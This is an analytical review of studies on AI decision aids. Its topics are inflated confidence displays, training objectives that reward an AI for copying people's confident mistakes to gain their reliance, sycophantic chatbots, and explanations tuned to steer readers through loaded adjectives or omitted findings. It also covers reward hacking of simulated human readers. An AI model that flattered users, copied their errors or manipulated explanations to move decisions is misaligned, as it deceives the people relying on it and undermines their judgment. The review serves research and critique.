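| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

When the AI overstated its confidence by ten points, people lost more than a third of the benefit of its advice. Without a warning, they accepted bad advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the calibrated AI. When the AI understated its confidence, they rejected good advice 83% of the time, up from 73%.

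How much better the AI was than the people may partly explain the difference from Vodrahalli and colleagues' results. Unaided participants got 65.1% of these photos right, only five points below the AI. Adding the 11.9-point gain from calibrated advice gives about 77%, which is better than the AI alone. People did well here by following the AI on the right photos, so a display that pushed them towards following it everywhere could only pull their accuracy back towards 70%. For paintings, the advice was 26 points better than the people, so following it everywhere would have lost much less accuracy.

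Most people didn't notice the false confidence. Without a warning, only 26% of the participants with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one described it correctly, and most thought the confidence was about right. With the warning and feedback, about three quarters recognised the problem. But they did no better, so telling people about the false confidence didn't make up for it. They accepted less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, and they trusted its predictions less even though its accuracy was the same.

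More feedback can help people correct for an AI's overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right, using only its stated confidence, and were told after each of 50 trials whether the AI had been right. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with the other AIs whose confidence rose with their accuracy. When the AI was right more often at low confidence than at high, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

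This weakens Vodrahalli and colleagues' assumption that people do not change how they respond to the altered display. Their participants got no feedback on individual questions. Users who do get feedback may learn to discount an inflated figure, which would undo both its benefit and its harm. However, Li and Steyvers gave participants immediate feedback, and their only task was to judge the AI. Many radiologists would wait months to learn whether a reading was right.

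### Confidence that fits what the person already knows

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a calibrated figure may also fail people who use it sensibly. The figure is calibrated on average over all the cases that receive it, but a clinician needs to know what it means for scans that already look suspicious to them. In this invented example, each cell of the table represents a quarter of the scans and gives the share with disease.

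| | AI shows a 40% chance of disease | AI shows a 60% chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician doubts there is disease | 10% | 80% |
| Clinician suspects disease | 70% | 40% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because the columns average the 40% and 60% it shows. The clinician's hunches are informative too, because the rows average 45% and 55%. But when both lean towards disease they are often wrong, perhaps because the same harmless scars mislead them. The best rule is to call disease only in the 80% and 70% cells, which is right on 75% of scans. Under this rule, a suspicious clinician calls disease when the AI shows 40% but not when it shows 60%. A clinician who becomes more willing to call disease as either signal rises can be right on at most 70%.

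Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence human-aligned if the chance of the outcome never falls when both the AI's confidence and the person's rise. The AI doesn't have to agree with the person. They prove that when alignment is perfect, a person who is more inclined to predict the outcome as both signals rise can reach the best possible result, and that small violations worsen the result only slightly. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, it would show 10% or 80% to a clinician who doubts the patient has the disease and 70% or 40% to one who suspects it. The best rule is then to diagnose disease when the figure is above 50%. The figures are all accurate, and they are more informative than before because they take the clinician's judgment into account. This method requires the clinician to record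 that judgment first and the developer to have enough past cases at each level.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez offer their account as an explanation for the finding that uncalibrated confidence can lead to better decisions, but it describes a different failure from Vodrahalli and colleagues' account. Alignment depends only on the order of the AI's confidence figures, and the altered display keeps that order. The display can't have made the advice better aligned, so its benefit must come from how people respond to the size of the figure.

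The evidence for alignment is promising but limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 answers that Vodrahalli's group had collected on the same four tasks. People with AI advice beat the AI alone only on cities, the task with the best alignment. The researchers urge caution because this compares four different tasks, not the same task with better and worse alignment. Paintings and cities had both the most accurate advice and the best alignment, so these data cannot separate the effects of accuracy and alignment.

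*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a partly visible pile. The AI was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But a developer usually can't change the evidence people see. When the researchers instead recalibrated the AI's figures for the worst-aligned group, the improvement was only about two points.

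Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to use an AI. Without it, a person has to learn what to do for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. If they have four levels of confidence and the AI has ten, that is 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, they only have to learn four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove a version of this in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. Without alignment, the payoff lost while learning over T decisions grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T) in the worst case, where H and B are the numbers of confidence levels for the person and the AI. With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm loses at most an amount proportional to √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI has.

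They also ran learning algorithms on the card-game data and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster on everything except the census task, even though alignment was imperfect. But the algorithms found out the true answer after every decision, whereas a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. People may also learn differently from algorithms.

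A person's confidence may also depend on the AI's. About 200 participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines how people's self-confidence drifts towards an AI's stated confidence, and warns that this could leave them worse at judging when to rely on themselves. If clinicians' confidence shifted in this way, a developer who had calibrated the AI's figures to their original judgments would have to collect new records.

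### Confidence in words

Language models often express confidence in words such as "certainly" or "I'm not sure", but the experiments above used numbers or markers on a scale. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the overreliance described in its title. It also cites work by Xu and colleagues in which medium levels of expressed uncertainty increased trust, so more certain wording may not always increase reliance. In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether players switched to its answer, and that the quality of its explanation changed the effect substantially.

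Language models may also start out overconfident. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites research showing that human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are right, and that reward models, which predict these ratings during training, tend to favour certainty over accuracy. If users already accept confident answers too readily, scoring their final decisions would reward more hesitant wording, the opposite of what Vodrahalli and colleagues' training produced.

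## Can agreeing with a person's mistakes raise the team's score?

The altered displays in the last section were trained one case at a time. But people remember how an adviser did earlier, so a recommendation on one case can change how much they rely on the adviser in the next. If a team objective includes this effect, an AI can score better by repeating a person's mistakes than by correcting them.

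### How contradiction enters the team loss

*Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (Mahmood, Lu and Yin, 2024) assumes a simpler rule, in which people keep their own answer if their confidence is above some threshold and otherwise take the AI's. It proposes weighting each training case by the chance that the person will take the advice. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a case gets a weight of 0.1 when people are 90% confident and 0.5 when they are 50% confident. Correcting a confident mistake then earns little or nothing, because the person will probably ignore the correction, but repeating the mistake never earns more.

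Amin and colleagues changed one part of the rule so that unsure people follow the AI only with probability r, which equals 1 minus the rate at which the AI contradicts them when they are confident. If the AI contradicts them in 20% of the cases where they are confident, they follow it with probability 0.8 when they are unsure. The researchers reasoned that people who feel sure of an answer take disagreement as a sign that the AI is bad.

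To see what this does to the score, count mistakes as shares of all cases. Let A be the mistakes the person makes while confident. On the unsure cases, let H be the mistakes the person would make alone and M the AI's mistakes. If d is the contradiction rate on confident cases, then r = 1 − d and

team loss = A + r × M + (1 − r) × H = A + M + (H − M) × d.

The term (H − M) × d rewards agreement when the AI is better than the person on the unsure cases. H − M is then positive, so each time the AI contradicts the person on a confident case, the loss increases. The formula doesn't reward correct answers on confident cases, because the person never uses the AI's answers there.

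In an invented example, half the cases are confident ones. The person errs on 20% of the confident cases and 50% of the others. Two versions of the AI each err on 20% of the other cases. On the confident cases, one version is always right, and the other copies the person's answers, including the wrong ones.

| | Always right on confident cases | Copies the person on confident cases |
|---|---|---|
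| Contradicts the person on confident cases | 20% | 0% |
| Probability r of being followed on unsure cases | 0.8 | 1 |
| Team's errors on confident cases | 20% | 20% |
| Team's errors on unsure cases | 26% | 20% |
| Team's errors overall | 23% | 20% |
| AI's own accuracy | 90% | 80% |

The copying model scores three points better on the team objective, although it is ten points less accurate alone. Within the rule, this gain is real because the person would have made the confident mistakes anyway, and now follows good advice on all the unsure cases instead of four in five.

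The reward for agreement grows as the AI gets better at the unsure cases. If it erred on only 10% of them, contradicting the person on confident cases would lower the team's score by four points instead of three. If the AI is worse than the person on the unsure cases, H − M is negative, and the AI scores better by contradicting people when they are confident, because this makes them less likely to follow it.

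#### The mistakes must be predictable

In one part of their analysis, Amin and colleagues assume that the AI's mistakes on confident cases are unrelated to the person's. With two possible answers, the contradiction rate is then

d = α × e + (1 − α) × (1 − e),

where α is the person's accuracy on those cases and e is the AI's error rate. For a person who is right 80% of the time, this is 0.2 + 0.6e, which is lowest when the AI makes no mistakes. Under this assumption the most accurate AI is also the most agreeable, and the incentive to copy mistakes disappears.

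The copying model violates the assumption because it errs exactly where the person does, which it can do only if it can predict their mistakes. If a radiologist slips at random on one scan in five, the answer most likely to match theirs is still the right one. But if the radiologist regularly mistakes a certain kind of harmless scar for a tumour, a model can learn to do the same. Amin and colleagues consider random slips more plausible where people are confident, but they acknowledge that people and models can share systematic errors. A chatbot that reads someone's opinion before answering can copy any mistake in it without learning a pattern.

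### The simulated test

Amin and colleagues tested their approach on WoofNette, a set of images assembled by Mahmood and colleagues. It contains five everyday objects that people recognise easily, such as golf balls and parachutes, and five dog breeds that they often confuse. People working alone correctly identified 65.1% of the images.

| AI | What its training aims at | AI alone | Simulated team |
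|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accuracy on all images | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | Agreement with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | Accuracy where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Behaviour-aware | The team loss above | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive, told when the person is confident | Switching between aligned and complementary | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive, using the models' own confidence | Switching between aligned and complementary | 82.6% | 75.1% |

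The people who received this advice were simulated. The simulation used data from a pilot study by Mahmood and colleagues, in which people labelled 500 images about nine times each. It measured people's confidence about an image by the share who chose the most common label, and a neural network estimated this share for the other images. For each test image, the simulation drew the person's own answer at random, using a table of how often people confuse each category with each other one. It also drew a confidence threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, then applied the reliance rule and recorded whether the final decision was right.

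The behaviour-aware AI was therefore trained and evaluated with the same rule. The results show that a model can exploit the rule, but they can't show that people follow it.

The behaviour-aware AI was 4.9 points less accurate alone than the standard AI, but its team scored 1.8 points higher. That fits the incentive to agree, but it doesn't show that the AI copied people's mistakes. The complementary AI was four points less accurate alone than the behaviour-aware one, because its training largely neglected the easy images, and its team scored 0.9 points lower. Since people are usually right about the images they find easy, the reward for agreement probably made the behaviour-aware AI more accurate on those images. The simulation is also a weak test of copying because the simulated person's mistakes are random draws, which an AI can match reliably only where people usually mistake one category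 for another.

Agreement alone made the simulated team less accurate than people without any AI. With the aligned AI, the team was right on 60.7% of images. People followed the AI's advice on the hard images, where that advice was poor.

### One model to earn trust, another to correct

A single model may struggle to agree with people where they are confident and outperform them where they are unsure. Amin and colleagues prove that, when these goals conflict, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy on the unsure cases by a larger amount as the model approaches maximum agreement. They therefore train an aligned model to reproduce people's answers on the confident cases and a complementary model to learn the correct answers on the unsure ones. The person sees one recommendation per case.

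Ideally, the system would choose between the two models based on how confident the person is. It usually lacks that information, so in practice it shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. Amin and colleagues prove that this shortcut lowers team accuracy by at most a small amount ε compared to the ideal version, under two main conditions. The aligned model must be at least as confident as the complementary model whenever the person is confident. Where the aligned model's answer is also shown to an unsure person, it must be at most ε less accurate than the complementary model.

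They also give a lower bound on the gain from using two models instead of one:

gain ≥ κ × μ × p × (1 − p) × D² / 2.

Here p is the share of confident cases, κ is 2α − 1, D measures how far apart the two models' parameters are, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises as a model moves away from its best setting. Two models therefore help most when people are reliable on their confident cases, both kinds of case are common, and the two jobs require very different models. The bound applies to a weighted sum of disagreement on the confident cases and errors on the unsure ones, so it is only a guide to the actual team loss, which multiplies the two.

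In the invented example, a perfect pair would copy the person whenever they were confident, get an r of 1 and leave the team with a 20% error rate, the same as the single copying model. The scheme makes it easier to agree with people without losing accuracy elsewhere, but it never corrects a person's confident mistakes.

The six-point gain over the standard AI on WoofNette may also have little to do with trust. The researchers stopped training each model early, at about 65% accuracy, so that people would still have something to contribute. Two such models, each good at a different half of the images, were 82.6% accurate together, compared with 69.9% for the standard model. Some of the team's gain probably comes from this better advice. The two models scored 7.5 points higher without the simulated person, who ignored their advice whenever they felt confident.

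### Does agreement earn reliance?

The best evidence for the rule is an experiment that Amin and colleagues cite in its support. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, had 301 people predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. In the first phase, everyone judged the same 20 cases, on which people tend to be confident, with advice from an AI that was right on 70% of them. The AI was designed to agree with the usual human answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, depending on the group. Nobody learned whether their own answers or the AI's were right. In the second phase, all groups got identical advice on ten cases that people find hard.

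The AI that always agreed in the first phase copied all six of the majority's mistakes. The AI that agreed least corrected all six but made six mistakes of its own on other cases. When the AI disagreed with people on the hard cases, they switched to its answer more often if it had agreed with them before (p = 0.006 across the three groups). They did so whether its advice was right or wrong, so agreement also increased overreliance.

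The effect was much smaller than the rule assumes. Actual agreement in the first phase rose from 45% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest, so under the rule r should have risen by about 46 points. The measured difference in switching was 0.49 standard deviations. A share between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.5, so the difference was at most about 25 points.

The effect of earlier agreement on reliance also depended on people not knowing how accurate the AI was. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants between the phases that the AI had been right on 50% or 80% of the first cases. Accuracy then affected reliance, and earlier agreement had no significant effect. Among those told 80%, people who had seen more agreement relied on the AI slightly less, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that when an AI has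 often contradicted people, learning that it is accurate may make them doubt themselves.

A third experiment varied whether people were sure about the cases on which they agreed and disagreed with the AI. Disagreement on confident cases reduced reliance when people had also agreed with the AI on confident cases, but not when they had agreed mostly on cases they were unsure about. So even without accuracy information, reliance depends on more than how often the AI contradicts people on confident cases.

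In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested within three years, and had the AI match each person's own answer on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. More agreement did not reliably increase reliance on later cases, but it did make people more confident in their own predictions when they got no feedback on outcomes. The experiment doesn't test the rule directly, because the researchers varied agreement on cases where people were unsure and told them that the AI was well calibrated. But it suggests a side effect that the rule leaves out. If agreement makes people more confident, their confidence may pass the threshold on more cases, and they may stop using the AI there.

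The experiment by Mahmood and colleagues offers an indirect test with real decisions. In it, 130 people each classified 18 WoofNette images with either a standard AI or one trained with the confidence weights. On the images that a predictor marked as easy for people, the weighted AI was right 64% of the time, against 85% for the standard one. It almost certainly contradicted people more often on those images, so the rule predicts that they would follow it less on the hard ones. But there the weighted AI was nine points more accurate than the standard one, and the people using it were eight points more accurate. If reliance had clearly dropped, their gain would have been smaller. Overall, people were right on 75% of images with the weighted AI and 68% with the standard one. However, 18 images may be too few for people to lose trust, and the experiment doesn't show what happens over months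 of use.

#### Agreeable chatbots

Newer experiments show how people react to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. However, chatbots can learn this from user ratings, which are a different objective from the team's result.

In one study, agreement earned trust only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told a language model to put accuracy first, be somewhat agreeable or be very agreeable, and compared these versions with a default given no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on a test of truthfulness, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the very agreeable version 9%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or had it comment on their emails. They trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default.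 The agreeable versions did not earn significantly more trust than the default, which already agreed with users a lot. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either, so the extra trust in the default did not visibly improve them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a clearer effect on trust in experiments on personal conflicts. Participants trusted a sycophantic AI more, felt more strongly that they were in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. Sycophantic help can also directly hinder people from correcting their misconceptions, as Bo and colleagues found in a technical task (cited by Naveed and Fain).

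The largest experiment suggests that ordinary chatbots correct people on balance. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions from a pool of 30 tasks, such as investing money or updating a probability. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, the conversation moved people away from their leanings, and the choices of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

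A version instructed to be more sycophantic influenced people less, and it did not significantly change how far apart their choices were compared with having no AI. People also rated it as less useful and less enjoyable.

These chatbot experiments measure how agreeing with someone on a question affects their trust or their decision on that same question. The team loss rewards agreement on one case because that agreement makes people follow the AI on another. Of the experiments above, only those by Lu and Yin and those by Fogliato and colleagues measure this carry-over directly. Only Lu and Yin found a clear effect, among people who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy.

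### If confident people sometimes listen

The rule also assumes that confident people never take advice. Suppose instead that they accept a correction with probability s. Suppose too that each point of contradiction lowers r by k points, where Amin and colleagues set k to 1. In the invented example, the copying model still leaves the team with 20% errors. With the model that is always right on confident cases, the team's error rate in percent is

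20 + 3k − 10s.

Contradictions lower the team's score by 3k points because people follow good advice less often on the unsure cases. Accepted corrections raise it by 10s points because confident mistakes make up 10% of all cases. Copying therefore gives a higher score only if s is below 0.3k. If k = 1, the accurate model does better when people accept more than three in ten corrections. If k is about 0.54, the highest value consistent with Lu and Yin's first experiment, it does better when they accept one in six.

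How often confident people listen to the AI seems to depend on the task. In Mahmood and colleagues' experiment, people working with the weighted AI were right on 85% of the easy images although the AI was right on only 64%, so they seldom took its bad advice there. But it is easier to dismiss a wrong label on a picture of a golf ball than to recognise one's own mistake. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists were right far less often when the AI's rating was wrong, which suggests that they often set their own judgment aside. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also moved away from their first leanings, though the result does not separate the confident ones from the rest.

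Training optimizes for the response model's predictions, even if they don't match how real users behave. With k = 1 and s = 0, copying the person's mistakes scores three points higher in training. If the real users have k = 0.5 and accept half of all corrections, copying leaves them with a 20% error rate, compared with 16.5% with the accurate model. The simulated team score can't reveal this because it is calculated from the same assumptions. A developer would have to measure how often confident people change their minds when an AI contradicts them, and an AI that has already learned to agree with them provides no data on this.

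## What does a model learn when its explanations are scored by people's decisions?

A written explanation gives a model many more ways to influence a decision than a confidence figure or a label does, because the model can choose which facts to mention and how to describe them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write explanations and scored each one by the predicted chance that its reader would decide correctly. The readers had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short text.

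### From volunteers' decisions to a reward

Shu and colleagues collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release. GPT 5.4 summarised each post and wrote a new one from the summary, so every human text had an AI counterpart. Three commercial language models then wrote explanations for 60% of the texts. Each explanation consisted of two to six hints beginning "Look for", with no verdict. One sample hint is to look for em dashes. The researchers banned verdicts because they wanted readers to examine the text instead of anchoring on the AI's answer.

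Over four months, 2,452 volunteers on a public research website made 21,263 decisions with these hints, and the site revealed the right answer after each one. They were right 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance. They correctly identified 61.2% of the human texts and 41.2% of the AI texts.

These decisions trained the human response model, which the researchers call a simulator. A frozen copy of Qwen 3.6, an openly available language model, processes a text together with its hints. Five small neural networks then convert its internal representation into the probability that a reader will answer "AI". If q is the predicted probability of the correct answer, the reward for a set of hints is

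max(1 + ln q, −5).

A q of 0.9 gives 0.89, a q of 0.5 gives 0.31 and a q of 0.1 gives −1.30. The floor of −5 applies only when q is below about 0.0025.

A second copy of Qwen learned to write the hints through reinforcement learning, on texts the simulator had not trained on. It wrote eight sets of hints for each text, and training made it more likely to write the sets that scored above the average of the eight. Small penalties discouraged long hints and drift from the original model's writing. The correct answer is used only to compute the reward, so the model has to work out for itself who probably wrote each text.

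On unseen texts, the simulator predicted 71.0% of decisions correctly. A version that received the text without the hints predicted 60.8%, so the hints affect what people decide. The researchers compare the 71.0% with a ceiling of 72.9%, the score from always predicting the majority answer to each pairing of text and hints. But they computed that ceiling from the same decisions it predicts, with about four decisions per pairing, which inflates it. If four people flipped coins, their majority answer would still match 69% of their flips on average. If readers were 71% predictable on every pairing, a ceiling computed this way would be about 75%. The gap between the reported 71.0% and 72.9% is therefore surprisingly small, and both figures are worth recomputing from the released data.

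### The trial with new readers

Shu and colleagues then randomly assigned 693 new participants to receive hints from one of four models, all built on Qwen. The first had learned from the simulator of human decisions. The second had learned from a simulator of synthetic decisions, which Qwen made while role-playing a participant. The third was rewarded for getting its own verdict right, and the fourth was trained to write hints that an AI judge preferred. The participants made 7,455 decisions on 678 texts that none of the models had trained on. The estimates in the table adjust for differences between texts and between readers.

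| What the training rewarded | Readers' accuracy | On human texts | On AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by simulated humans | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Correct decisions by simulated AI participants | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own correct verdict | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Approval from an AI judge | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

Training on human decisions produced better hints than the three other rewards, with a result of 63.7% (95% confidence interval 60.4% to 66.8%) and a lead of 8.6 to 12.7 points. The rise from 51.3% to 63.7% is weaker evidence, because the 51.3% comes from the earlier volunteers, who read hints by other models. Nobody in the trial judged texts without hints, so it can't show how much the hints help compared with none.

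### Evidence or a hidden verdict?

Suppose the model works out that an AI probably wrote a post. It could give the reader hints about a pattern that AI writing really tends to show, which the reader could recognise and use to reach the same conclusion. It could also describe an ordinary phrase in words that make it sound machine-made. If both sets of hints lead 64% of readers to answer "AI", the model gets the same reward for either.

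The ban on verdicts doesn't prevent the second approach. Shu and colleagues discuss an AI-written post whose supposed author is "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint can imply an AI author by describing this phrase as a neatly balanced contrast, or a human author by describing it as informal and emotive.

Such wording is associated with large differences in people's decisions. The researchers listed words that imply a human author, such as "awkward" and "typo", and words that imply an AI, such as "balanced", "calibrated", "smooth" and "structured". Among the first volunteers, readers of AI texts were right 65.3% of the time when the hints leaned towards AI and 37.3% when they leaned towards a human. The hints were not randomly assigned, so part of the gap may come from differences between the texts.

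In the published examples, the trained model's hints for one AI-written post point to "carefully balanced disclaimers", "emotionally calibrated appeals" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences". Its hints for a human-written post point to "grammatical awkwardness". The other three models described the same AI-written post in terms that suggest a human author, such as emotional vulnerability and conversational filler. The researchers print only four texts with their hints, so the examples can't show how common the pattern is, but they fit a model that has learned to express its verdict through adjectives.

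A hidden verdict could account for the whole result. The model that trained on its own verdicts was right on 85.7% of test texts, so Qwen can do this task well. Assume that the trained hints imply a verdict that is right equally often, and that readers follow it 69% of the time whatever the text contains. They would then be right on

0.857 × 0.69 + 0.143 × 0.31 = 63.6%

of texts, almost exactly the measured figure, without having understood anything about AI writing. A follow rate of 69% is plausible, since the first volunteers went along with the leaning of the hints on AI texts 63% to 65% of the time. But readers who followed the hints less and weighed the evidence better could also reach 63.7%, and the trial can't distinguish the two.

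The logarithm in the reward even sets a target for how many readers the model should persuade. Suppose that AI wrote 80% of the posts that look a certain way to the model, and that a share r of simulated readers answers "AI" to them. The average reward is

1 + 0.8 ln r + 0.2 ln(1 − r),

which is highest at r = 0.8. This is the same property that makes log-loss reward honest probabilities. Here it rewards the model for persuading 80% of readers of something it has 80% confidence in. Those readers would be right 68% of the time, compared with 80% if they all answered "AI". The researchers note that their reward keeps the ranking of explanations for any single text, which is true when the answer is fixed. Over many posts that look alike to the model, the ranking can change. They suggest comparing their reward with one that pays for predicted accuracy directly, which in this example would favour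 persuading everyone. The difference matters only if hints can move that many readers.

### Tests that would separate the two

One test is to remove the hints and see whether readers do better on new texts, as they should if they learned what AI writing looks like but not if they learned to follow adjectives. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) judges explanations this way, by how well learners do once the explanations are gone. The test needs a control group that gets feedback but no hints, because feedback alone can teach the task. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Czech speakers judged pairs of texts, and those who got immediate feedback became significantly more accurate. In Shu and colleagues' trial, accuracy rose by roughly two points over ten texts. Their analysis fits one practice effect for all four groups, so it can't show whether the trained hints taught people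 faster.

Failing this test wouldn't prove that the hints were a hidden verdict. A colleague who points at a shadow on a scan may help a radiologist see it without making the radiologist better at finding the next one. A developer who wants people to gain lasting skill has to reward that separately. Harvard's engineering school describes a system by Buçinca and colleagues that chooses between giving a full recommendation, a partial explanation or nothing. They can train it either for immediate accuracy or for longer-term learning. People working with the version trained for accuracy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation.

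Accuracy on the texts that the model misjudges would be more informative. If readers just follow a hidden verdict 69% of the time, they will be right on 69% of the texts where it is correct and 31% of those where it is wrong. Readers who use the hints to examine the text should lose less accuracy on the second group, since what they find will sometimes contradict the hint. Comparing both figures with the accuracy of readers who get no hints would show whether the hints reduce accuracy when the model is wrong.

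This test requires knowing which verdict a set of hints implies. One way to find out is to show people the hints without the text and ask who wrote the text. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues did something similar with a trained language model as the reader. They wanted explanations that help an observer predict a model's answer, and they counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could predict the answer from the explanation alone. About 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset and 97% in another leaked, so leaking isn't a fault in itself. They measured how much explanations helped in the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, then averaged the two. *Evaluating Explanations* questions whether this average solves the problem when trivial explanations give the answer away.

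Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that helped a simulated observer, with a penalty for leaking the answer, and this improved their measure in some settings. Developers could add a similar penalty to the reward for correct decisions. The penalty would probably lower the score, because it would also apply to hints that honestly point to strong evidence, since these give away the answer too.

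### Choosing the decision first

Shu and colleagues criticise two earlier methods for steering people to a target decision without clarifying the truth. But their own reward doesn't measure understanding either. The three methods differ mainly in the decision they target.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied explanations that score how much each feature of a case, such as age or occupation, contributed to an AI's recommendation. They trained a model to predict people's decisions, using decisions by 272 people across four tasks. For each new case, they chose a target decision, then started with random scores and adjusted them until this model predicted that people would choose the target. The scores still had to add up to a total that supported the AI's actual recommendation. The method needs no access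 to the AI whose reasoning the scores are supposed to describe.

In one experiment, the targets disadvantaged a group, for example by labelling men as high earners and women as low earners. People's decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. In another experiment, the target combined the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgments, which was generally more accurate than either alone. People's decisions then became significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. People did not rate the altered explanations as significantly less transparent, useful or trustworthy than standard ones in either experiment. So scores that began as random numbers improved decisions, which means better decisions aren't proof that an explanation is accurate or that its reader understood it.

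The target can also be the AI's own recommendation. In Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, people traded shares in a simulation with the help of an AI that predicted prices. Each day the system could show any combination of nine explanations (three highlighted charts and six sentences), which gave 512 options. It chose the one that a model of users' responses predicted would bring the person's order closest to the order the AI would have recommended, without showing that order.

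In a period when the price predictions were right 75% of the time, people who saw the selected explanations followed the AI more closely in their orders and generally earned more than people who saw all the explanations or only those for the likeliest prediction. In a period when the predictions were right 33% of the time, no better than chance, people who saw the selected explanations didn't follow the AI more closely, and they earned less than those who saw all the explanations. These comparisons are rough because each group had only 31 to 40 people in each period. But they illustrate a weakness of aiming for agreement, since the system selects explanations in the same way whether or not the AI's advice is good.

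### Rewarding what the reader lacks

A reward doesn't have to simulate a human reader. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, whose team overlaps with Shu's, trained a model to pick out findings that add something to a recommendation the person already has. In one of their tasks, a vision model estimates the risk of heart dysfunction from an X-ray, and the language model searches the radiologist's written report for findings that the estimate misses. Its reward is based on

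best average payoff given the estimate and the findings − best average payoff given the estimate alone.

Both terms assume an ideal decision-maker who knows how findings and estimates relate to the outcome. A finding that the estimate already reflects adds nothing, and one that doesn't appear in the report earns zero. If no finding would help, the model receives the maximum score for reporting none.

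In a content moderation test, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic after seeing how one group of annotators had judged them. They were right 60.9% of the time when they also saw the system's findings, and 49.8% of the time without them. People shown a direct prediction from a model trained on the same data were right 48.2% of the time, although the prediction carried at least as much information. They apparently used specific findings but made little use of a prediction alone. Two physicians who reviewed the findings for six heart patients thought most of them made medical sense, though the system missed one patient's history of heart problems.

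A model gains no reward from using loaded adjectives with an ideal reader, but it can still steer that reader by leaving findings out, because the reward treats an unreported finding as absent. Suppose the report for a patient with dysfunction mentions an enlarged heart, which suggests dysfunction, and clear lungs, which count against it. If the two findings together would lead the ideal reader to the wrong answer, the model scores higher by reporting only the enlarged heart. Guo and colleagues build their training examples on this principle, using each case's known outcome to find the smallest set of real findings that gives the best decision. The model may therefore report only true findings but select them according to its guess about the patient.

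### Exploiting the simulated reader

Using a simulated reader to compute the reward creates a further problem, because training reinforces whatever scores highest, including hints the simulator overrates. Suppose eight sets of hints would each lead 60% of people to the right answer, and the simulator's estimates scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of five points. The highest of the eight estimates will average about 67%. Training reinforces the set with that estimate, though it works no better on people than the others.

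Random errors like these mostly cancel out over thousands of texts, but systematic ones accumulate. If the simulator overrates the effect of the word "calibrated", the model will use the word more often, and predicted accuracy will rise while real accuracy stays the same. The simulator's estimates also become less reliable as training goes on, because it learned from other models' hints and must now judge a new style. Shu and colleagues limit this by averaging five networks and penalising drift from the original model. However, the simulator processes text through the same version of Qwen that the hint writer started from, so it may overrate patterns that Qwen detects easily and people miss.

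Their second comparison model shows that a simulator can fit its data well and still be badly misleading. It was trained on decisions by Qwen's synthetic participants, who were right 76.4% of the time, far more often than the human volunteers. The simulator predicted those decisions almost perfectly, but real people given hints trained against it were right only 55.1% of the time. Shu and colleagues suspect that Qwen already had the knowledge needed to recognise AI text, so its decisions revealed little about which hints help people who lack it.

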